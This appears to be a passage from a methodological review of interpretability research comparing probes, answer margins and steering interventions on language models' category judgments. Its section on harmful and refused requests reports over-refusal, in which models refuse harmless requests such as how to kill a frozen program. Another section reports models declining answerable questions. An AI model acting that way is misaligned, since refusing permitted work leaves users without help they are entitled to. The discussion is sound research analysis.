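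A researcher could instead set the cutoff for clothing using clear cases, but these would not determine it precisely. In the logic experiment, the margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlapped, so moving the cutoff in either direction caused errors, and those errors determined the best cutoff. If every garment had a margin above 5 and every vegetable a margin below 1, any cutoff from 1 to 5 would classify them all correctly, but a bandaid with a margin of 3 would count as clothing only under cutoffs below 3. Correcting a threshold can therefore show that a model distinguishes members from non-members without showing where it places a borderline case.

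### Examples, rewording and reasoning

Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly moved the threshold. With four examples, the 0.6B model's offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and its accuracy rose from 50 to 81.9 percent. The AUC of its margins rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. These figures cover 1,120 trials, because the examples came from two of the argument patterns.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples and the one-number correction do mostly the same thing. That is true of the average margin, but less so of individual items. The rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79. If the margins were normally distributed and each set had its cutoff at the median, that correlation would imply agreement on only about 80 percent of the items. The examples may therefore have changed about one verdict in five compared with the corrected cutoff,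 even though the two methods were almost equally accurate. AUC does not detect changes in order among the valid conclusions or among the invalid ones. A study of borderline cases would need to check the order directly, because it is trying to measure each item's position.

To test whether the explanation held more widely, the researchers ran five models from three families in 120 combinations of model and prompt. They varied the phrasing, the order of the options and the words used for the two answers. In 90 of the combinations, the answer words had a relevant meaning, such as "yes" and "no". Accuracy in those 90 fell as the offset moved away from zero in either direction, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was close to 50 percent however well the margins ranked the items.

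Some of this relationship is unavoidable, because on a balanced test, pushing the cutoff far enough to one side always brings accuracy down to 50 percent. But the experiments also showed that rewording the prompt mostly moved the cutoff rather than changing the ranking. Each model's accuracy varied two to eight times as much across prompts as the AUC of its margins did. Correction reduced the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022. However, the researchers had to estimate a new correction for each prompt. When they applied one prompt's correction to a phrasing with a very different offset, accuracy was only 63 to 75 percent.

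The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters as answers, and the reversed rankings described earlier came from larger models in this group.

When the 0.6B model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2 percent, about equal to the probe's 89.8 percent. Moving the cutoff could achieve at most 81 percent. The written steps probably added computation that the immediate answer lacked, though Villuri and colleagues did not investigate how.

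The published figures for the 4B model also let us calculate how often the probe and the model's answers agreed. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 trials incorrectly, and the probe was right on 63.4 percent of those, or 52. The probe was right on 95.0 percent of all trials, so it was wrong on about 60, and the model got about 30 of those right. Because each trial had only two possible verdicts, the probe and the model disagreed only when exactly one of them was right. That happened on about 82 trials, so they agreed on 93 percent. The probe was right in 52 of the disagreements and the model in about 30, so a disagreement did not reliably show which one was wrong.

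### How much of the signal is logic?

The probe may have detected that a conclusion sounded implausible without relating it to the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by training one probe on hidden states from prompts without premises and another on hidden states from prompts with a different argument's premises. These probes had AUCs of 0.817 and 0.828, compared with 0.962 for a matching probe trained with the right premises. Much of what the probe detected was therefore in the conclusion alone.

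The result depended heavily on the type of false conclusion. For negated sentences, a probe without the premises still scored 0.933. When the false conclusion swapped the roles of two things, that probe scored only 0.592, while the probe with the premises scored 0.915. This gap is the best evidence from the logical arguments that the hidden states reflect whether a conclusion follows, but it rests on only 46 role swaps. Nearly nine in ten of the false conclusions in the main test were reversals.

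This also affects the comparison between probe and margin, because a probe trained mostly on reversed statements could learn to detect signs of negation that the model's answer does not use. The paper gives the probe's AUC for each kind of false conclusion but only an overall AUC for the margin, so it is unclear how much of the probe's 0.076 lead comes from judging validity better.

A second task removed plausibility. An ant started at a fixed point and made a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. Each false position was the true endpoint of another route with the same number of moves. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of 0.500, the same as guessing.

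| Route length | AUC of answer margin | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The 0.6B model again answered "yes" every time. On the longer routes there was little for either method to find, which is reassuring because it shows that the probe does not score highly on every task. On the shorter routes, the probe's lead over the margin was 0.118, larger than on the logical arguments. The probe scored 0.204 above the guessing level of 0.5, while the margin scored 0.087 above it, less than half as much. Villuri and colleagues argue that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their own result suggests that this may be less true when a model has only partly worked out the answer.

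They also asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For the 4B model, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 when two other language models marked the conclusions under a strict standard. The models often failed by writing fragments, so these mistakes were visible in the text. Researchers who probe freely written answers, as Orgad and colleagues did, need to make this comparison before attributing a probe's success to hidden knowledge.

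These models all have at most 8 billion parameters, and the arguments are artificial. The category also has no borderline members, since a logician could tell whether each conclusion follows.

### Numbers on either side of ten

With numbers, a researcher can move toward a boundary one step at a time. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. These distances depended mainly on the ratios between the numbers, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. In the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation between the measured distances and the differences between the numbers' logarithms was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for plain numerical differences.

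A second experiment by Cacioli looked for categorical perception on top of this pattern. In people, categorical perception means that two stimuli are easier to tell apart when a category boundary lies between them than when they are equally different but belong to one category. Speech sounds are the standard example. For language models, Cacioli used distance between hidden states in place of ease of discrimination and compared two descriptions of it:

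continuous: d(a, b) ∝ |log a − log b|

with a boundary: d(a, b) ∝ |log a − log b| + λ·c(a, b)

Here c(a, b) is 1 if the numbers lie on opposite sides of the boundary and 0 otherwise, and λ is the extra separation. The ratio of 10 to 9 is smaller than the ratio of 9 to 8, so the continuous description puts 9 slightly closer to 10 than to 8. The second description can put 9 farther from 10 than from 8.

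The description with a boundary at 10 fitted better in all six models, at every layer that Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere. The table shows how much adding the boundary raised the rank correlation with the measured distances, and how the models answered when asked about the number of digits.

| Model | Gain from a boundary at 10 | Answers about digit count |
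|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | Switch sharply at 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | Switch at 11 or 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat version | 0.023 | Change gradually, never cross 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | About 50% throughout |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | About 50% throughout |
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 0.032 | Uninformative |

A boundary at 100 produced much larger gains, from 0.162 to 0.476. As a control, Cacioli tested a boundary at 15, where the number of digits does not change, and the continuous description fitted better in every model. A second control, at 150, did show gains, of 0.012 to 0.042. These were much smaller than the gains at 100 but overlapped with those at 10. The effect at 100 is therefore convincing because of its size, while the effect at 10 is convincing mainly because it recurs across models and is absent at 15.

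Another control used 17 invented words, such as "glorp", in place of numbers. The words showed no consistent boundary effect when the prompt gave them no order. When the prompt gave them an order, a small effect appeared at the position corresponding to 10. It was about half as large as the effect for actual numbers in Qwen and the chat version of Llama, and at most an eighth as large in the other models.

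### Can the other four models identify the boundary?

Cacioli concludes that four of the six models have a categorical structure in their hidden states but cannot report the category, and attributes the difference to the models' architecture. The evidence for the categorical structure is good. The evidence that the models cannot report the category comes from questions in which the model had to choose option A or option B, and there are other explanations for those results.

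One is position bias, a preference for an option because of its letter or place. Cacioli tried to cancel it by asking each question twice, swapping the options the second time. This prevents position bias from looking like knowledge, but it does not recover knowledge that the bias hides. Suppose a model adds 5 to the logit of A whatever A means, and its preference for "one digit" over "two digits" is 2 for the number 9 and −2 for the number 10. When A means "one digit", the margin for A over B is 7 for the number 9 and 3 for the number 10. When the options are swapped, the margins are 3 and 7. The model picks A all four times, so both numbers score 50 percent for "one digit".

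Half the difference between the two margins recovers the lost preference, which is (7 − 3)/2 = 2 for the number 9 and (3 − 7)/2 = −2 for the number 10. Mistral's flat scores, which Cacioli attributes to extreme position bias, are consistent with either a perfect distinction of this kind or none at all. Only the margins would show which is true. In the logic experiment, margins revealed the ranking behind the constant "yes".

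Llama's scores suggest a different problem, a bias toward one description. Swapping the options cancels a bias toward a letter but not a bias toward a meaning. If Llama favored one description for every number, its scores could change with the number and still stay on one side of 50 percent. A threshold offset would produce this pattern. However, the pattern doesn't establish that Llama distinguishes one-digit from two-digit numbers. A score that rises smoothly with size would also put 1 to 9 below 10 to 20, and would have an AUC of 1 for a boundary at 10 or anywhere else. A better test is whether the margin jumps more between 9 and 10 than between other neighboring numbers.

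A threshold offset may also explain why Qwen's answers switched at 11 or 12. Taken literally, the answers classified 10, and perhaps 11, as having one digit. Cacioli counted this as a success because the switch was close to the true boundary.

Cacioli offers neither explanation, but two of the models' other results make a problem with the questions more likely. In the earlier study, Mistral was right 50.0 percent of the time when asked which of two numbers was larger, because of position bias. Cacioli says that formatting was not to blame and infers that Mistral lacked a working link between its representation of numbers and its answers. Yet both Mistral and Llama scored at least 97.6 percent on number comparisons in another test in the same paper. In the later experiment, Mistral scored at least 99.9 percent when asked which number was larger. Since the failure disappeared when the prompt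 changed, it is hard to attribute to the model's architecture.

The other case is Phi-3.5-mini, which performed at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger. The logits of its two options differed by only 0.005 on average, compared with about 8 or more for the four chat models that did the task well. But Villuri and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini judged logical conclusions correctly 92 percent of the time when it answered in words. A model that can do that can probably tell which number is larger. A mismatch between the prompt and the answer tokens that the researcher scored would explain the near-zero differences more easily.

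The letters may cause errors, since arbitrary letters could reverse a model's ranking in the logic experiment. If a model matches the letters to the right categories in one arrangement and the wrong ones in the other, averaging the two will again give about 50 percent. Other answer formats can cause similar problems. Cacioli later asked seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer trivia questions and state their confidence. Replacing a 0–100 confidence scale with ten categories cut most models' trivia accuracy from 59–76 percent to 0.2–4.2 percent.

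In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models to write how many digits a number has instead of answering with a letter. Qwen2 was right almost every time on the shortest numbers, so an open question can work, although a Qwen model had also passed the test with letters. A simple check would be to ask Llama, Mistral and Phi the same open question.

The boundary also seems to affect the answers of two models that supposedly cannot report it. When Cacioli asked them which of two numbers was larger, the gap between the two options' logits was wider for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary than for pairs with a similar ratio on the same side. The average gap was 8.39 for opposite sides and 7.77 for the same side in the chat version of Llama, and 10.59 and 10.16 in Mistral. Since a positive whole number with more digits is always larger, a model could use digit count to answer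 this question without being able to name the category, but the information would still be affecting its output as well as its hidden states.

### A boundary made by spelling

Ten is no further from nine than nine is from eight, but the notation changes at 10 from one digit to two. Cacioli accepts that the form of the input probably causes the extra separation. Most of the models also use one more token for 10 than for 9. The two Llama models use a single token for each number and still show an effect, though their gains are the smallest in the table. A difference in token count therefore isn't necessary for the extra separation, but it may add to it.

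Other research confirms that models mix the value of a number with its spelling. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The difference between two numbers' logarithms alone explained about 61 percent of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance alone explained about 21 percent, where edit distance is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Together they explained 73 percent. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that models represent a number digit by digit rather than as a single value.

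These findings suggest a simpler explanation for the extra separation at the boundaries, which is that it might reflect the number of edits rather than the number of digits. Changing 8 to 9 takes one edit, 9 to 10 takes two, and 99 to 100 takes three. The controls at 15 and 150 cannot rule this out, because changing 14 to 15, 15 to 16, 140 to 150, or 150 to 160 takes only one edit. Better controls would be 20 and 200, because going from 19 to 20 takes two edits and going from 199 to 200 takes three, but the number of digits stays the same. If extra separation appeared there too, it would not be specific to the categories that Cacioli asked the models about.

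Even if digit count is responsible, the boundary between 9 and 10 is weaker evidence of a category than a boundary between clothing and other things would be. A model receives different strings for 9 and 10, so its hidden states would probably separate them even if it had never learned to group numbers by length. No feature of spelling unites "shirt", "scarf" and "trousers", so a separation between clothing and other things would have to come from what the model has learned about the words.

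The same concern applies to the logic experiment, where the word "not" can separate two groups of sentences just as an extra digit can separate two groups of numbers. The role swaps control for this by keeping the words the same, and the ant's routes do so by drawing the true and false positions from the same set. The number experiment has no equivalent control. Writing the numbers as words would partly address this by removing the extra digit that distinguishes "10" from "9".

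### Hot and cold

Cacioli also tested one boundary that does not come from spelling. For temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, the second description added a boundary between cold and hot at about 22 °C. The continuous description fitted better in all six models. It also fitted better than a description with a boundary at 43 °C, where English has no obvious division. Cacioli concludes that a category in language alone is not enough to produce the extra separation, but notes that "hot" and "cold" are vague and depend on context.

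The null result does not fully support that conclusion. In the identification questions Cacioli reports, models judged whether numbers were small or large, or how many digits they had. Cacioli reports no question about whether a temperature was hot or cold, so the boundary at 22 °C was the researcher's assumption. A model might place the boundary at 15 °C for the weather and at 40 °C for a bath. Without the models' own hot-or-cold answers, we cannot tell whether their hidden states and verbal judgments agree.

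The test also looked for a sharp step, which is the wrong shape for a category with borderline cases. Between clearly cold and clearly hot lies a range that people might call cool, mild or warm. If a model's hidden states changed quickly across that whole range, a single step at 22 °C could still fit them badly. A more suitable description would use human votes:

d(a, b) ∝ distance on the temperature scale + λ·|v(a) − v(b)|

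where v is the share of people who call a temperature hot in a stated context. If 20 percent call 15 °C hot for a summer day and 90 percent call 30 °C hot, the predicted extra separation is 0.7λ. Between 45 and 60 °C, where nearly everyone would say "hot", it is close to zero. The researcher could then put the same question to the model at each temperature, record the margin between "hot" and "cold", and see whether the margin changes fastest over the same range in which the hidden states spread apart.

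## Does changing the internal category change the judgment?

A probe can agree perfectly with a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change that part of the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. For example, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature and measured the model's preference for the letter S. Few researchers have run this kind of test on categories of everyday things.

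### Adding and removing a direction

Let v be a direction of length 1, such as the normalized difference between the average hidden states of garments and other things. The two most common interventions are

adding: h′ = h + a·v

removing: h′ = h − (v·h)v

where a sets the strength and sign of the push. Removing v puts every item at the same point along that direction, so a model that relied on v alone could no longer tell a shirt from a cucumber. The model runs its remaining layers on h′, and the researcher compares the new answer margin with the old one. Because almost any large change will disturb a model, the researcher also needs to try random directions of the same length.

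The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where the margin is u·h. If we ignore the rescaling there, the new margin is

m′ = u·(h + a·v) = m + a(u·v)

Every item's margin moves by the same amount, so the push only shifts the threshold. If it lowers the margins by 0.2, the answer for a bandaid with a margin of 0.1 switches to "no". A push at an earlier layer can affect items unequally, but the answers for items near the boundary will still tend to switch first. A changed answer about a bandaid is therefore weak evidence that v represents clothing, since many unrelated directions could move a margin by 0.2. Comparing the average change in the margin with the change from random pushes is a better measure.

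The same formula explains how a good probe can give a bad direction for pushing hidden states. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the probe's weights of (1, 5) and the answer's weights of (1, −5) ranked the items almost identically. But u·w = 1 − 25 = −24, so pushing the hidden states in the probe's "clothing" direction would make the model less likely to answer "yes".

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this difference matters in practice. They built a family of directions

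w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for interference, as a trained probe does. A very large λ gives Δμ itself. To compare directions fairly, they chose strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally.

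Researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for pushing were closer to the mean difference (Δμ) than the best directions for detection were. If pushing along a probe's weights does nothing, the model may still use the category, so a researcher should try pushing along the mean difference before concluding that it doesn't.

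### Numbers and events

In the digit-count experiment in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli intervened on the chat version of Llama-3-8B. Cacioli used a linear probe to find the direction from numbers below 10 to numbers of 10 or more, then shifted hidden states along it while the model decided which of two numbers was larger. The experiment measured how much this changed the difference between the two options' logits.

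| Layer | Change from category direction | Average change from ten random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The effect was about 34 times as large at layer 5 as at layer 16, even though the extra separation at 10 is clearest in the middle and late layers. Cacioli concludes that the layers where the category is easiest to read are not the ones that drive the judgment.

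The size of the pushes casts doubt on that conclusion. Cacioli scaled each push by the length of the probe's weight vector at that layer, and a probe needs smaller weights when the groups are farther apart. Suppose the two groups are 2 units apart at an early layer and 20 units apart at a later one. To output 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the probe needs a weight of 1/2 at the early layer and 1/20 at the later one. A push equal to the weight then covers a quarter of the gap at the early layer but only 1/400 of it at the later one. The pushes may therefore have been smallest at the layers where the groups were most clearly separated. The random pushes also had less effect in later layers. Relative to them, pushes along the category direction were half as effective at layer 23 as at layer 5.

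The outcome measured was the model's confidence that 12 is larger than 9, which is also not a category judgment. It is unclear how pushing every number toward "two digits" should affect that confidence, so its rise at layer 5 and fall at layer 8 are not evidence for or against the idea that the direction means "two digits". Even the largest change was small compared with the usual gap of about 8 logits. A more direct test would be to ask the model how many digits a number has and measure whether the push changes the margin between "one" and "two". This would be especially useful in Llama, whose answers to that question never crossed 50 percent.

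Lepori and colleagues used their difference vectors for probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events to steer the text written by two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the models 30 unfinished sentences, added a difference vector multiplied by five at every token, and collected five continuations of each sentence. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with a screwdriver or a new engine. It wrote a rubber band when steered toward "improbable", a broken mirror when steered toward "impossible", and a smile when steered toward "inconceivable".

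Lepori and colleagues measured the effect by calculating how surprising each continuation was to the model without a push. Surprise rose in the expected order, from no push to pushes toward "improbable", "impossible" and "inconceivable". But the unpushed continuations began with the model's five most likely next tokens, so they would score low anyway, and any damage to the model's output would raise the score. The researchers did not test pushes in random directions for comparison, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. Some continuations do look like damage. When pushed toward "impossible", Llama proposed treating a wound using a "Japanese" or a "French". When pushed toward "inconceivable", it still described an ordinary event, someone hitting a ball with a bat.

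A push can also change which category a model takes its examples from. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), models listed things from memory while researchers pushed them toward a new category. The next item came from that category with a probability of up to 0.68 in Gemma-9B when the push was an average over the category's members, and up to 0.45 when it came from a category label. But listing items from a category is different from judging whether something belongs to it, such as whether a bandaid is clothing, so these results don't show that a push changes the model's judgments.

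### A direct question about the category

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, did ask for a classification. They studied a distinction from behavioral economics between paper losses, on investments a person still holds, and realized losses, on investments the person has sold. People tend to take more risks after paper losses than after realized ones. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of paper and realized scenarios to compute a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, the mean difference in activations between the two kinds. The direction also separated new scenarios, including some written by another model, though less clearly when the prompt asked for a bet.

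They then pushed the model along this direction while it chose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength of push. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed toward "realized", but also rose by 12 francs when they pushed the opposite way. If this direction controlled the wager, the two pushes should have had opposite effects.

As a further check, the researchers asked the model to classify 648 scenarios as "realized" or "paper". It chose "realized" for 14.0 percent of them without a push, 19.8 percent with a push toward "realized", and 12.0 percent with a push toward "paper". Both pushes shifted the answers in the intended direction but affected few scenarios. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 52 percent because the model chose "paper" for most scenarios of both kinds.

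The strong preference for "paper" could be a threshold offset, but Walsh and Barkett report only the chosen labels, not how the scenarios ranked by answer margin. They also warn that some classification prompts contained the instructions twice, so they treat this part of the study as a diagnostic check. The experiment is still one of the few to combine a readable internal category, a verbal judgment about it and an intervention. The intervention changed at most about 6 percent of the judgments.

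### If dogs are daxable, are corgis?

The best evidence that models use category membership when they answer comes from *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025). The paper is about property inheritance, the inference that what is true of a category is true of its members. Its prompts used an invented property, as in "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" A model can't have learned which things are daxable, so it has to rely on the relation between dogs and corgis.

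Psychologists have two competing accounts of this inference. In one, people consult a stored taxonomy, in which a corgi is a kind of dog. In the other, they judge how similar the two things are. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extended properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. If people relied only on a taxonomy, they would extend the properties to both equally readily.

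Rodriguez and colleagues paired 44 categories with 1,281 kinds of things, which gave 2,016 true pairs. They added an equal number of false pairs, half with the non-members most similar to the category and half with the least similar. They measured similarity in two ways. One used vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three things. By this measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to birds than a penguin is (0.82), while a cabinet scores 0.08. The other used word-sense vectors from a separate language model.

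They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With non-members chosen by the odd-one-out measure, the models gave the taxonomically correct answer for 79 to 85 percent of pairs. The probability of "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since members are more similar to their category than most non-members are. But similarity also made a difference among members alone and among non-members alone. On average, the models favored "yes" for members with low similarity and "no" for non-members with high similarity, except Llama-3-8B, which leaned toward "yes" for those non-members.

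For the intervention, Rodriguez and colleagues exchanged part of the hidden state between two prompts. The base prompt might ask about birds and robins, where the answer should be "yes", and the source prompt about birds and orchids, where it should be "no". The new hidden state is

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen set of directions. A method called distributed alignment search learns those directions from 3,000 training examples. If they carry the relation "is a kind of", the model should now answer "no" about robins. The score is the share of new examples in which the answer matches the relation in the source prompt. Doing nothing would score about 0.5, because the two prompts often have the same answer anyway.

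The exchange worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the early to middle layers. It worked poorly at the first noun, as expected, since a model that has read only "birds" cannot yet have compared them with robins. As a control, the researchers trained the method to make the model produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". Scores were always lower with these words, so the method was not simply forcing outputs onto the model.

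They then tested the learned directions on conflicting pairs, which are members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. The table uses the odd-one-out measure.

| Model | Correct answers without intervention | Exchange score, all pairs | Exchange score, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
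| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models. But with the word-sense measure, scores fell only from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85, so the degree of entanglement depends on the similarity measure.

The drop in the table may also come from the models' ordinary mistakes. The exchange scores for all pairs are nearly the same as the models' own accuracy. If about half the pairs conflict and the models are right on 95 percent of the rest, their overall accuracy implies that they are right on only 63 to 75 percent of the conflicting pairs. An exchange that perfectly reproduced the model's usual behavior would then score about as low as these did. If so, the directions encode whatever relation the model uses, including its tendency to treat bees a little like birds, and hidden states and answers would match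 more closely than most probe studies have found.

Inheriting a property is still not the same judgment as belonging to a category, as Sloman's penguin example shows. The pairs also came from fixed lists with no disputed members. To adapt the method to a disputed case, a researcher could take the learned part of the hidden state from "clothes are daxable, are bandaids?" and put it into the same question about shirts. If the answer margin fell only partway toward its value for a lamp, bandaids would lie between shirts and lamps along the directions that carry category membership.

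### Categories a model should act on

Some categories matter mainly because a model should behave differently toward their members. For example, it should decline to answer an unanswerable question. Declining is different from saying that the question is unanswerable, because a model could correctly label a question unanswerable when asked and still try to answer it when given only the question.

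In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal category and the model's behavior differed widely. On a set of 3,369 questions, a linear probe separated the answerable from the unanswerable with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) of 97.4 percent. Yet the model declined to answer 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions and 27 percent of the answerable ones, so whether it declined was almost unrelated to whether the question had an answer.

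A probe could do well by distinguishing two styles of question, because the answerable questions came largely from existing trivia and fact-finding tests, while the unanswerable ones included opinions, hypotheticals and predictions. Offering a view on a matter of opinion is also not obviously a mistake, and the model may decline an answerable question because it lacks the answer. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that the model recognizes unanswerable questions but disregards this when it responds.

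Sadeghi and Becker intervened on a related category, whether a model knows the answer to a question. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times by sampling. The researchers then found the internal direction that separates questions a model answered correctly at least once from questions it never answered correctly, and pushed the models toward the "unknown" end.

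The push raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, where the model seldom repeated its wrong answer. The rate rose by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors, where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least four of the five samples. Shifting a cutoff would have a similar effect, because it changes the cases already close to the cutoff. When a correct answer had appeared among the samples, the push rarely made the model give it. The direction therefore affected whether the models answered, but it did not supply the missing facts.

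In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a language model's errors in medical triage. They wrote or collected 400 patient messages, and physicians judged that 144 of them contained a hazard needing attention. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, or 45 percent. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

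That figure is an AUC minus a detection rate, which are different quantities. The probe could also have relied on who wrote each message. Physicians had written 200 of the messages, and 132 of those were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real ones. A classifier that only recognized which messages physicians had written would have an AUC of 0.83. A larger problem was that the program used to search the model's replies for key phrases missed advice in the third person, such as an instruction to contact the patient's doctor. A better program raised the detection rate from 45 to 73 percent, so about half of the supposed misses may have been hazards that the model had flagged in other words.

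The interventions had modest results at best. In the table, an error is corrected if the model flagged a hazard it had missed before, and a detection is lost if the model stopped flagging a hazard it had caught before. The first two rows use Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computations through 33,732 labeled medical concepts, and the other rows use Qwen.

| Intervention | Errors corrected | Detections lost |
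|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing from missed toward detected hazards, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Pushing from missed toward detected hazards, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first and fourth interventions would look partly successful without the random rows. Only the strongest push, at strength 10, corrected many more errors than it caused. There was no random push at that strength for comparison, but a random push at strength 5 corrected 3 errors and lost 9 detections, so the direction probably mattered. The push may still not have improved the model's medical judgment. If half of the misses were due to phrasing, the difference between "missed" and "detected" hidden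 states would partly reflect phrasing, and the push could have corrected errors by changing the words the program searched for.

The sparse features are a poor test of the method. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the same 400 messages, and on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, far more than the handful expected. Random features had no effect either.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

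A refusal doesn't necessarily show that a model has classed a request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. At the last token of the user's request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last token of the full prompt, just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

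The distinction matters for requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. Models sometimes refuse these, which is called over-refusal. When they did, the hidden states at the end of the request were still closer to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. A researcher who inferred the model's category from its refusals would therefore draw the boundary of "harmful" too widely.

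Zhao and colleagues also tested the model's verbal judgment by asking, after each request, whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push made the model refuse those requests when they appeared without the question.

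The first result is convincing because a model usually begins with "Certainly" when it agrees to help, so a general tendency to refuse could not have produced that answer. The second result is weaker because a push toward refusal probably favors the word "No", and could have kept the answer there whatever happened to the judgment of harm. Swapping the words, so that "No" meant harmful, would help to separate the effect on word choice from the judgment of harm. Even so, the harmfulness result clearly shows a change along a category's direction altering the model's own statement about membership, which the number and event experiments did not show.

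### The same probe on another model's hidden states

A probe can also predict a model's behavior from properties of the prompt that any language model would represent. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, measured how much this contributes, using 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as a message with an unkind purpose. Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of them and usually complied with the other 58. A probe on its hidden states just before it replied predicted whether it would ask a clarifying question, with a balanced accuracy of 86.6 percent.

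Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had read the same requests but had not written the replies. This probe reached 72 percent. Since guessing gives 50 percent, 22 of the first probe's 36 points above chance could have come from the requests, some of which were more ambiguous than others. The remaining 14 points are better evidence of something particular to the larger model, though that model may just represent the requests in more detail.

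The same control would be useful for everyday categories, because different models' hidden states have much in common. Suppose a clothing probe on one model correctly predicts 80 percent of that model's answers about bandaids and other borderline items. If a probe on a different model's hidden states predicts the same answers equally well, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence of a boundary specific to the first model.

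Interventions gave further evidence that Llama's internal category affects whether it asks clarifying questions. Jalal-Kamali computed the mean difference at layer 40 from half of the requests and applied it to the other half. Llama asked for clarification in 40 percent of replies without a push, 0 percent with the strongest push away from asking, and 86 percent with the strongest push toward it. Those two pushes were large, about as long as a typical hidden state at that layer, but the replies remained fluent.

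Removing the direction from every layer was a gentler test of whether the model normally relies on it. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 replies to 9, and from 23 to 5 when Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data. Removing a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most replies.

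## What a disagreement shows about understanding

Suppose a probe classifies bandaids as clothing, the model answers that they are not, and both results stay the same when a researcher changes the wording and the training list. Suppose also that pushing hidden states along the probe's direction changes the answer only slightly. More measurements of the same kind won't show which result reflects the model's real category, because that depends on what it takes to understand a category.

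### Competence and performance

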